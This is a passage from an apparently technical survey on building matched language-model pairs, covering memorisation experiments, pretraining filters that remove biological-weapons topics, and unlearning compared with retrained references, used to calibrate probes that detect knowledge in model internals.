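Wei and colleagues measured memorisation by the probability the model assigns to a text, by whether it ranks the correct answer above alternatives, and by whether it can generate the missing part. They used only the model's outputs in all three tests and treated the results as lower bounds on what it had memorised.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the number needed to detect it depended on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage significantly raised the probability the model assigned to it, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16 copies. On three of the benchmarks, a single copy of a question with its answer raised the accuracy of models trained on the smaller corpus.

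On nearly all the tests, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion when both saw the same number of copies. The authors call this dilution. Larger models memorised more from the same number of copies. Among 1-billion-parameter models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, with widths adjusted to keep their size roughly constant, the deeper ones memorised slightly more.

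Memorisation also depended on when the texts were inserted. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. The model that received them only in the first quarter showed no memorisation by the end of training. Checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps show that scores on texts with 256 copies rose while the insertions lasted, peaked when they ended, and then decayed. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model.

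Two models can thus receive the same dose of inserted text and have very different knowledge. The last-quarter model is the safer positive control for calibration. If both runs used the same seed and data order, it may also be better matched to the standard model, since the first insertion comes three quarters of the way through training. The first-quarter model trained on the texts but can no longer produce them, so a probe that separated its 256-copy texts from its zero-copy texts would be evidence of a trace that the output tests miss.

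### Reading a detection curve

A brief search found no published study that has run probes, activation differences or crosscoders on the Hubble pairs. The nearest thing to a detection curve is the suite's membership inference benchmark. Wei and colleagues tried four published methods of telling inserted texts from zero-copy texts, all based on a model's token probabilities. The simplest uses the model's average prediction error on the text. The table gives this method's AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from unpopular books.

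| Copies | Biographies, 8B perturbed | Biographies, 1B perturbed | Biographies, 8B standard | Books, 8B perturbed | Books, 1B perturbed | Books, 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.486 | 0.996 | 0.730 | 0.540 |
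| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.545 |

The standard model trained on none of these texts, so any departure from 0.5 in its columns comes from chance differences between the groups of texts. With 100 texts at 256 copies and 2,800 at zero copies, the AUROC of a test that can't tell the groups apart would have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

The columns for the perturbed models are dose-response curves, with the number of copies as the dose. If a researcher requires an AUROC of 0.9, interpolating between doses on a logarithmic scale puts the 8-billion-parameter model's detection limit at about 17 copies of a biography or 39 copies of a book passage. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the limits are about 54 and 154 copies. The detection limit of this simple test therefore varies by a factor of about nine, depending on the model and the kind of text.

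More copies do not always make detection easier. In the larger model, MinK%++, generally the most effective of the four methods, scored 0.987 on book passages inserted 64 times but only 0.949 on those inserted 256 times. A researcher who tested it only at 256 copies, the highest number, would have underestimated it.

The same design works for any internal test that gives each text a score. One example is a probe meant to detect whether a model knows an invented person's birthday. The researcher fits the probe on some of the biographies and holds out the rest for measurement. The threshold is the score that only 5 percent of the held-out zero-copy biographies exceed. The probe's sensitivity at each dose is the share of held-out biographies at that dose that score above the threshold.

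Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares are:

| Copies | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 64 | 88% |
| 256 | 99% |

The detection limit, here the smallest dose that the probe flags 80 percent of the time, lies between 16 and 64 copies. The probe flags 52 percent at 16 copies and 88 percent at 64, so 80 percent is 28/36, or 0.78, of the way between them. Each step in the table multiplies the dose by four, so the detection limit is 16 × 4^0.78, or about 47 copies. Requiring 95 percent sensitivity would raise it to about 155.

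These figures are less precise than they look. If the share at 64 copies comes from 200 biographies, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83.5 to 92.5 percent, and that uncertainty alone could put the 47-copy limit anywhere from 42 to 55 copies. The researcher should also run the probe on the standard model with the same threshold procedure. The standard model's curve should stay near 5 percent at every dose, because that model trained on none of the biographies. If the curve rises, something other than the planted text is raising the scores.

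A detection limit of 47 copies would let an auditor draw a definite conclusion when the probe finds nothing. The probe would probably have found a fact that a similar model had read 64 times in this form. But the auditor could conclude very little about a fact that the model had read four times, since the probe misses four out of five of those.

### Texts with zero copies

Zero-copy texts are useful controls because they are tested on the same model as the inserted texts, so any accident of training applies to both. They also let a researcher separate knowledge of a text from familiarity with its style, which a plain comparison of two models does not do.

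Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models gave higher probability than the standard models even to biographies with zero copies in the training data, because they had learned the template and the usual combinations of nationality, birthplace and university from the other biographies. A probe that scores higher on zero-copy biographies in the perturbed model than in the standard model is picking up this familiarity. It is picking up something about the particular people if, within the perturbed model, it scores higher on 64-copy biographies than on zero-copy ones.

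Using both models also corrects for chance differences between the groups of texts. For texts inserted once, the larger perturbed model's AUROC is nearly the same for biographies (0.538) and book passages (0.539), but the standard model's is 0.489 and 0.522. Subtracting leaves 0.049 for biographies and 0.017 for books, so most of the apparent signal for books appears even without insertion. Both differences are small and could still be largely noise.

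A zero-copy text is a fair control only if the model did not learn about it from another text. ELLie fails this condition. WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, fails it in the opposite direction. Its items come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. Wei and colleagues inserted at most one item from each pair, and the perturbed models did worse on the partners of inserted items than on unrelated items they had never seen. Using those partners as the "knowledge absent" cases would make the contrast with the inserted items too large and the probe look better than it is. Researchers should therefore randomly assign related items as a group.

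Wei and colleagues also used zero-copy texts to judge unlearning. They took the larger perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried to remove half of the 256-copy texts with three published methods, searching over many settings for each. A successful method would lower the model's results on those texts to the standard model's level without changing its results on the other 256-copy texts or the zero-copy texts. All three methods moved the model towards the standard one on the texts to be forgotten, but none succeeded, because they also damaged its results on the texts to be kept and the zero-copy texts. The general pattern was the same when the researchers gave the methods the texts to be kept as examples of what to preserve. This damage makes such an unlearned model a poor substitute for the standard one.

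### Memorised text and usable knowledge

The perturbed models certainly trained on the inserted texts, but an auditor usually wants to know whether a model can use a piece of knowledge, and verbatim repetition is an unusual way to acquire usable knowledge. The invented people's identifiers, which are random strings, are an extreme example. The models could pick the right identifier from a list and could continue a biography with it given the preceding sentences. Given only the person's name, they wrote something generic instead. A probe that reads activations from the name alone might find nothing for the same reason, so a detection curve applies to the kind of prompt used to measure it.

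Results differed for other facts in the same biography. Given only the name and nationality as context, models picked out most attributes almost perfectly at high doses but got occupation right less than half the time. The number of copies of a document is therefore only a rough guide to the dose of any one fact in it, and each kind of fact needs its own curve.

To test whether varied wording helps, Wei and colleagues trained two more models in which each copy of a biography or MMLU question was a different paraphrase. When the test supplied all of a person's other details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the missing one correctly 100 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the model trained on paraphrases. When the test supplied only the name, the paraphrase model did better at high doses. Training on paraphrases did not help on MMLU, and both models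 answered the original questions at chance level.

The biography result suggests that paraphrases produce knowledge that depends less on exact wording. The paraphrase models are therefore probably better positive controls when an auditor wants a probe to find facts rather than strings. A probe calibrated only on exact copies could do well by responding to a familiar sequence of words.

The chats are a harder case because the models trained on the conversations but never on the descriptions of the speakers' personas, such as a dancer who hates country music. The models memorised the conversations but could draw only weak inferences from them. When given a username, they chose among ten personas at close to the chance rate of 10 percent. When they were given a persona, their best accuracy in choosing among ten usernames was 34 percent, at 64 copies.

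### Many texts, few runs

Thousands of inserted texts make the curves precise. But the core suite has only one training run for each combination of size, corpus and data condition, so the curves show almost nothing about variation between runs. The suite also has no ordinary null pair, since no two of its core models differ only in seed.

The interference models partly fill the gap. The copyright-only model, the test-only model and the standard model of the same size and corpus were all trained without the biographies, so any two of them form a null pair for biographies. It helps that the data in each pair differ in unrelated insertions. But three models yield only one independent null pair, which is far too few for a useful bound on the false-positive rate.

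Applying the curves to a commercial model is harder still. Llama 3, which Wei and colleagues use for comparison, trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger corpus. If only the frequency of a text relative to the corpus mattered, a detection limit of 40 copies in Hubble would become 1,200 copies in Llama 3. But larger models memorise text from fewer copies, which lowers the limit, and text inserted late in training is memorised better than text inserted early. The Hubble results show the direction of each effect but do not extend far enough to estimate their combined effect on the limit for a model of that size.

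## Pretraining experiments that filter text out

Builders of a filtered pair remove real knowledge, which is scattered across papers, news reports, exam questions and forum posts, so they can't assume that the filter caught all of it. Hubble's builders could assume the knowledge was absent because it was about invented people.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents on topics related to biological weapons. They wanted to make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, harder to misuse, but their models can also serve as matched pairs. The filtered models seem fairly good as the models without the knowledge when a test covers specific facts, but it is doubtful that they lack general familiarity with the subject.

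### What the filter removed and what took its place

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final phase of pretraining on more selective text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract the 6,178 technical terms on this list from 15,231 papers on the target topics. The second stage is a classifier, a smaller language model finetuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It checks the flagged documents and clears those that only share some vocabulary with the target topics.

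The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same during pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing, and removed 4.96 percent of the documents there. The strongly and weakly filtered models therefore received different data only during annealing, the last eleventh of training.

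Filtering removed about 42 billion tokens from pretraining, if the flagged web documents were of average length. O'Brien and colleagues replaced them by training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, so the filtered models trained on some ordinary web pages twice. In the weak filter's annealing phase, they replaced the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. All the models thus trained on the same number of tokens, but the strongly filtered model may have trained on repeated web pages in place of the virology papers in the unfiltered model's data.

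### Evidence that the knowledge is missing

O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and viral vectors. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

In the cloze version of the test, the model is given only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answers, adjusted for length. On the 1,076 questions that work in this format, where guessing would score 25 percent, the unfiltered model chose correctly 36.3 percent of the time, the strongly filtered model 24.4 percent and the weakly filtered model 26.8 percent.

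The unfiltered model also scored fairly low, which makes these chance-level scores less conclusive. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, the unfiltered model's score of 36.3 percent means that it knows about 15 percent of the answers, or some 160. By the same calculation, after allowing for sampling error, the strongly filtered model could know up to about 3 percent and the weakly filtered one up to about 6 percent. The remaining 85 percent of questions show no contrast between the filtered and unfiltered models, because the cloze test doesn't detect the knowledge in either.

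A researcher who calibrates a probe on this pair should therefore use only questions that the unfiltered model answers correctly under several phrasings. With a single phrasing, more than half of that model's correct answers would be guesses.

The filter did little damage to the models' general abilities. Averaged over four general benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 56.1 percent, the strongly filtered model 55.5 and the weakly filtered model 57.9. Almost all of the weakly filtered model's lead comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which it scored 54.1 percent and the unfiltered model 47.1. The paper also reports a score of 51.9 for the unfiltered model on that test, so a large part of the gap is probably unrelated to filtering.

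The filtered models also relearned the removed subject far more slowly than models whose knowledge O'Brien and colleagues had suppressed after training.

### Scores above chance

The filtered models did better when given all four options. On the full benchmark, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent. Three other language models given the options without the question scored between 50 and 55 percent.

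O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three of those models answered correctly without seeing the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these shortcut questions, on the remaining 868, and in the cloze format.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
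| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

Even on the remaining questions, the filtered models scored about 9 points above chance, which is six times the standard error. They may have kept some of the target knowledge, or the questions may still contain shortcuts. Knowledge of ordinary biology could also help a model rule out implausible options, which would explain why filtering lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, even though other models can answer them without reading the question.

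O'Brien and colleagues favour shortcuts as the explanation. When they adjusted the models' activations to draw out correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not, which they attribute to general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. To check whether the filter had left the models unfamiliar with the exam format, they trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them. These results don't rule out partial knowledge, since recognising an answer is easier than assigning it a high probability unprompted.

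A model can beat chance without the relevant knowledge. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, asked an English model with no training on Persian to choose among five answers written in Persian. It scored 26.0 percent when the wrong answers were close to the right one and 31.4 percent when they were random, against 20 percent for guessing. They used these scores as baselines instead of 20 percent. A filtered model also needs a baseline from a model that is known to lack knowledge of the subject but is otherwise similar.

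An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model's score can move without new facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on the removed topics. One version replaced advanced details with plausible falsehoods, and the other replaced most of the content with garbled high-school cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing phase, expecting the false information to make a filtered model more resistant to relearning, but the papers often raised its measured knowledge.

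The researchers suspect that training on text that sounded like biology made the model better at exploiting cues in the questions. The milder rewrites deliberately kept elementary biology intact, so some true information may also have helped. Either way, a higher score was not evidence that the model knew the target facts, and a probe could respond to the same familiarity with biology-like text.

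The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer, so they are useful as controls without the knowledge only when the prompt does not state the target fact.

### Four ways a filtered model fails as a blank

The most obvious failure is that the filter misses documents. The blocklist caught 98 percent of the labelled test documents that contained target knowledge. But the test set consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of papers, and web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not be used to estimate how many relevant web pages contained none of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's error rate on the training corpus.

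Even a 2 percent miss rate matters in a corpus of 410 million documents. If, to take an invented figure, one document in a thousand contained the target knowledge, about 8,200 of them would get through. A model may not need many to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired basic French from short French passages in English documents.

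To check whether a filter missed relevant documents, researchers can train another model with a stricter filter. If the test finds less of the knowledge in that model, the original filter missed some. O'Brien and colleagues ran part of this comparison by filtering each phase of training with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist and the classifier. The four models scored between 24.4 and 26.8 percent on the cloze test, and stricter filtering had no clear advantage. The documents that the classifier cleared therefore added little that this test could detect. The comparison does not cover documents that the blocklist missed, because the classifier never read them.

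Builders can test the filter without an extra training run. Before filtering, they can add documents that state invented facts about the topic in many styles, then count how many remain afterward. This works like a matrix spike in a laboratory.

A model can also infer a fact from related ones, even if the filter removes every document that states it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge survives this way in small GPT-2-type models. For each fact the full model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity was very common.

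On the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5 percent in the full model to 17.3 percent in the filtered one. The full model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those. A researcher who assumed the filtered model lacked all 660 would be wrong on three out of five of them.

Some facts may have survived because the filter could not recognise every way of naming an entity and so missed some sentences. But Sindlinger and colleagues also estimated which training sentences had most influenced the full model's answers about the facts that did disappear. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. They cite Christoph and colleagues, who found that models recalled facts whose entities never appeared together, and who attributed this to common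 answers and related facts.

The losses may be overstated. Sindlinger and colleagues started both models from the same initial weights but used different data orders, and they trained only one pair for each corpus size. The filtered model also answered some questions that the full model got wrong. They attribute this to competition between answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the training text, the model may choose Prague when asked about the Czech Republic. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce both gains and losses, and a null pair is needed to measure how much of each it accounts for.

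A model may infer a removed fact from other mentions of its subject, so the control is a model trained without those mentions too. Oji and colleagues made this comparison by continuing to train an English model on Persian text. After training on the full Persian corpus, the model correctly answered 46.6 percent of Persian questions about 500 facts. Removing sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered this to 40.0 percent, and removing every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered it to 32.4 percent. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had linked subjects to answers across sentence boundaries.

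*Rewriting History* (2025) found a similar difference when it edited the data between successive checkpoints. After it removed text that mentioned both entities, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Removing every mention of the entities suppressed learning completely. This is a feasible way to make a model that lacks knowledge of a single person or city, but doing the same for a field such as virology, or a broader subject such as AI, would remove so much text that the two models would no longer match.

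Collateral removal is the opposite error: the filter removes knowledge that both models should share. Depending on the test set, 42 to 56 percent of the labelled documents that the blocklist flagged contained no target knowledge. Even the weak filter, which uses a classifier, removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect code from copying. A probe that separates the unfiltered model from the filtered one could therefore be detecting a difference in what they know about 2020.

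To check for this, builders can train a control model on a corpus that keeps the target documents but leaves out an equal amount of other text on the same topic. This model would know the target facts but lack some knowledge of the surrounding subject. A sound test should still detect the target knowledge in it. If the test gives the same result as it does for the filtered model, it is responding to the loss of the surrounding subject. For the text to remove, builders can use the documents that the two-stage filter first flagged and its classifier then cleared.

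Even a filter that makes no mistakes can change the data mix. Removing papers raises the share of web pages, and filling the gap adds repeated or new text. The control is a null pair, which compares the unfiltered model with one trained without an equally large random slice of the data, with the target documents kept and the gap filled in the same way.

Oji and colleagues trained a control of this kind. They removed 7.79 percent of the Persian text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or answer from their 500 facts. The model scored 47.2 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for the full corpus. Removing every mention of the subjects took out a similar amount of text, 8.50 percent, but lowered accuracy by 14 points, so the loss of volume cannot explain most of that drop. However, with 500 questions and one run per condition, an effect of a few points could go undetected.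 Similar accuracy also does not guarantee similar activations, so a researcher would still need to run the internal test on the random-removal pair.

Replacement text can have effects of its own. In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that kept the subjects' names. Accuracy fell to 28.0 percent, below the 32.4 percent from simple removal. The replacement should have produced a useful control for familiarity, a model familiar with the names but ignorant of the facts. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive sentences instead either weakened what the model already knew from English or lowered its general quality.

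### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Much collateral removal happens because filters discard whole documents to remove a few sentences. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's context, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input.

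For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. For both methods, the gap in equivalent compute grew with model size, so larger pairs should differ more in the target knowledge.

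Masking directly changes how the model is trained to predict text, so prediction error could overstate how much knowledge masking removes. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of questions. This is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than the multiple-choice scores in *Deep Ignorance*, though it comes from a smaller model and a different subject.

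The token-filtered models have a different weakness as negative controls. With removal, the unexposed model was trained on a placeholder that the exposed model never saw, and this alone may make its activations differ. Masking avoids the placeholder, but Rathi and Radford warn that the model could still form useful internal representations of the medical tokens in its input. A probe might then correctly find medical information in a model that was meant to lack it. Removing or masking an equal number of randomly chosen non-medical tokens, while leaving the medical text intact, would show how much the procedure itself affects a test.

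Rathi and Radford also cite 2025 experiments at Anthropic in which Chen and colleagues used classifiers to filter out whole documents. Rathi and Radford describe the approach as highly effective at suppressing capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing whole documents exposes these models to the same collateral losses as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Using the released models for internal comparisons

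O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and suggested using them to study how a lack of knowledge is reflected in a network's internals. A brief search found no published comparison of the models' activations, but one may exist.

Six of the models completed both training phases, with either no filter or different combinations of filters. Four are checkpoints from the end of the first 500 billion tokens. Another six have safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training to suppress the target knowledge, and the last two were trained on the corrupted papers. Most come with intermediate checkpoints.

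The unfiltered and strongly filtered models are the obvious matched pair. A model trained with the extra-weak filter, which removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of annealing documents, may serve as an intermediate case. The models trained on corrupted papers may also be useful, because they have read text in the style of the target field with most of the advanced content falsified. If a probe flags these models as having the knowledge, it may be detecting familiarity with that kind of text instead.

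The strongly and weakly filtered models are nearly a null pair. Both lack most of the target knowledge, and their first 500 billion training tokens went through the same filter. If O'Brien and colleagues annealed both from the same checkpoint, as the list of released models suggests, the models also share ten elevenths of their training.

The list has no second unfiltered model trained with a different seed, and no model trained with a random or same-topic slice of the training text removed. It also has no network with random weights, but a researcher could create one from the published configuration to check how much a probe learns during fitting.

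Training each missing control from scratch would take a lot of compute, since one model took about 15,600 GPU hours. Annealing alone should take about an eleventh of that, or 1,400 hours. A researcher could start from the strongly filtered checkpoint and anneal four copies: one on the full annealing mix, one on the filtered mix, one with a random slice removed and one with a same-topic slice removed. The first two would form a much closer matched pair than the unfiltered and strongly filtered models, and annealing all four would take less than half the GPU hours of one full run.

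The exposed copies would have only 50 billion tokens to learn the target facts from, so the researcher would first have to confirm with direct questions that they had learned them. They would also have learned them at the very end of training. In Hubble, models memorised late insertions better than insertions spread over the whole run, so a probe calibrated on these copies might look more sensitive than it would be for knowledge a model picked up earlier.

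## Unlearned models compared with models that never saw the data

Training a negative control like the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models from scratch takes thousands of GPU hours. By contrast, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) made each unlearned version of a 7-billion-parameter model in one pass over a small dataset, on a single consumer graphics card. If an unlearned model could replace one that never had the knowledge, researchers could build matched pairs for almost any subject with little computation.

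Several 2026 studies suggest that an unlearned model usually can't substitute for one that never saw the data. Unlearned models often give the same answers as a retrained reference while their activations remain different, and a probe can still find the supposedly forgotten knowledge in some of these models. An unlearned model is more useful for checking whether a test can detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal in its answers.

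### Three models instead of two

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model is meant to unlearn, and a retain set, which is the rest. To find out what unlearning leaves behind, they compare the unlearned model with the original and with a reference model retrained on only the retain set. The difference between the unlearned model and the reference shows how far unlearning fell short.

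Most evaluations compare only the models' outputs. They check accuracy on the forget and retain sets, and whether a membership inference attack can still pick out the forgotten examples. But two models can have identical outputs and different internals, because a network's last layer discards some of the information it receives. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this with a short construction. Let h be the activation just before the last layer and W the matrix of that layer's weights, so that the output is Wh. If some nonzero vector z satisfies Wz = 0, then

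W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

An unlearned model could therefore add z to the activation of every forgotten example without changing any output. For example, a layer that adds two numbers returns 5 for both (3, 2) and (4, 1), but a probe that reads only the first number can tell them apart.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that if two models produce the same outputs from different features, a single training step on their last layers can make the outputs diverge.

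Dolgova and colleagues also show why even perfect erasure may not reproduce the reference. They construct a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts every label. A more complex pattern predicts the labels in most of the data but predicts the opposite in a small group, and they scale the inputs so that the two groups' effects on learning this pattern cancel. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If they delete the small group and train from scratch, the network learns the complex pattern and almost ignores the shortcut. The reference therefore has a feature that the original never had, and erasure cannot add it.

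They then analyse unlearning in this setting. One common method trains the original model on the forget set with random labels. As training continues, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the complex pattern's approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the deleted fraction of the data. If ε is 1 percent, the limit is 49.5, whereas in the reference model the ratio approaches zero. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, eventually reaches the reference model's balance but can take nearly as long as retraining.

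The construction shows that an unlearned model can keep features that the reference lacks and lack features that the reference has. It is artificial, with only three numbers per input, and does not show how often this happens with real data.

### Unlearning a class of pictures

Most of the evidence on model internals comes from small image classifiers, because retraining them many times takes little compute. Yong and colleagues made a classifier unlearn one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. They trained ten reference models with different seeds in less than one GPU hour altogether, plus another that they held out to check their measures.

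In one test, they froze each network and fitted a linear probe to its activations, using pictures from all ten classes with the original labels. They then counted how many pictures of the forgotten class the probe identified. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of pictures and compares the pattern of similarities with another network's. A value of 1 means that the two patterns are the same. The networks do not have to use the same internal coordinates, so CKA works on networks trained separately.

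The table shows results for the original, the held-out reference and five unlearning methods. Two more methods seriously damaged accuracy on the other classes.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with references on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.580 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 0.800 |
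| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 70.2% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 74.7% | 0.087 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.630 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 0.627 |

All five methods succeeded when judged by outputs alone, but in four of the unlearned networks, the probe still identified 70 to 83 percent of the forgotten pictures. The right baseline is the 45 percent it identified in the reference network, rather than the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. The reference network never trained on the forgotten class, but the probe did, and it could use features the network had learned from the other nine classes.

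The network unlearned with SCRUB shows the risk of relying on one test. Its probe accuracy is almost the same as the reference's, so it would be a good negative control for this probe. But by CKA, it is further from the references than the original network was. A researcher could not have known which test it suited without a reference to compare it with.

Yong and colleagues used pairs of reference networks as null pairs to measure how much two networks differ when neither trained on the class. The 45 possible pairs gave a normal range for each of six internal measures. The held-out reference was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. The unlearned networks were clearly outside the range on all six measures, except for POUR-P, which was inconclusive on two measures of the classes to be kept.

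Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, unlearned one class at a time and tested how well it could still be recognised from the network's activations. They compared the unlearned networks with networks retrained without that class, and with an untrained network with random weights, which shows how much of a class the test can recover from the pictures' texture alone. On CIFAR-10, recognition was about 52 percentage points higher in the unlearned networks than in the retrained ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, the unlearned and retrained networks scored about the same, because retraining itself had removed little of the class.

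The CIFAR-100 result is a problem for retrained references too. If a network can build the features of a missing class from similar classes, leaving the class out of training does not keep the knowledge out of the network. Sindlinger and colleagues found that facts can survive filtering in much the same way. A random identifier has no related data from which a model could reconstruct it, so a retrained reference is a much safer negative control for it.

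Habbati and colleagues tested whether choosing particular weights to change makes unlearning more thorough. The choice made no measurable difference to how recognisable the forgotten class remained. Even before they restricted the update, about 92 percent of the squared gradient, which determines how strongly the forget set changes each weight, was in the network's last layers. If unlearning in a language model is similarly concentrated in the last layers, its earlier layers may remain close to the original's, and a probe there could find the knowledge almost intact.

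Unlearning can also damage general features. Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn 20 percent of the CIFAR-100 training data from a small image transformer. On a separate set of flower pictures, they measured how much of the retrained models' features was missing from the original model and from the unlearned ones. This discrepancy was 0.049 for the original and between 0.050 and 0.160 for the unlearned models, so none of them was closer to the retrained models than the original was. A new flower classifier reached 90.3 percent accuracy using the retrained model's features and 75.5 percent using those of the worst unlearned model. A matched pair made with such a model would differ in much more than the target knowledge, as the unlearned *Hubble* models also did.

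### Small and unstable differences in tabular data

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) studied individual records instead of whole classes. They trained small networks on ten datasets, such as income and medical records, and tried to make them forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the records. Each original network shared its random seed with a retrained reference network, so the researchers could compare activations directly.

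For each forgotten record, they calculated the cosine similarity between its activation in the unlearned model and in the reference. This measure depends on the direction of the activations but not their size. They averaged these similarities and subtracted the median similarity for retained records, so a result of zero means that the forgotten records match the reference as well as typical retained records do. The result was negative for all four methods at all three fractions, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases, although all the methods had passed the usual output tests.

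The differences were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and they depended on choices that should not matter much. In a simpler statistical test, all 12 cases were significant. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean instead of the median, only three remained significant and five changed sign. The main experiments used the whole dataset for every training step, but training on small batches, as is usual for language models, reversed the sign for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke attribute this to batch order, which makes the original and the reference diverge even with a shared seed.

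A second measure, which needs no reference, compares each forgotten record with its nearest neighbour among the retained ones. The score is 0.50 if forgotten records blend in with the rest. Image classifiers scored about 0.50 before any unlearning, which suggests they had memorised little about individual pictures. On the larger of two networks, one unlearning method then lowered the score to between 0.03 and 0.16, creating a large internal difference where there was little or no memorisation to remove.

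Face recognition data gave the opposite result. Cosma and Finke trained a network to classify gender and tried to make it forget particular people. The score was 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning and 0.70 to 0.91 after two of the methods, so the network still grouped those people's photographs together. An unlearned model can therefore contain leftover knowledge, artificial differences or both.

### The nearest result for language models

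Khan and colleagues used systems closer to language models. Each of the three systems attached an image encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters and was finetuned on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The forget set had 100 questions and the retain set had 900. The original and the reference started from the same released model, so their pretraining was identical, but the reference was finetuned without the forget set. Both learned through a small adapter with about 0.1 percent as many parameters as the full model.

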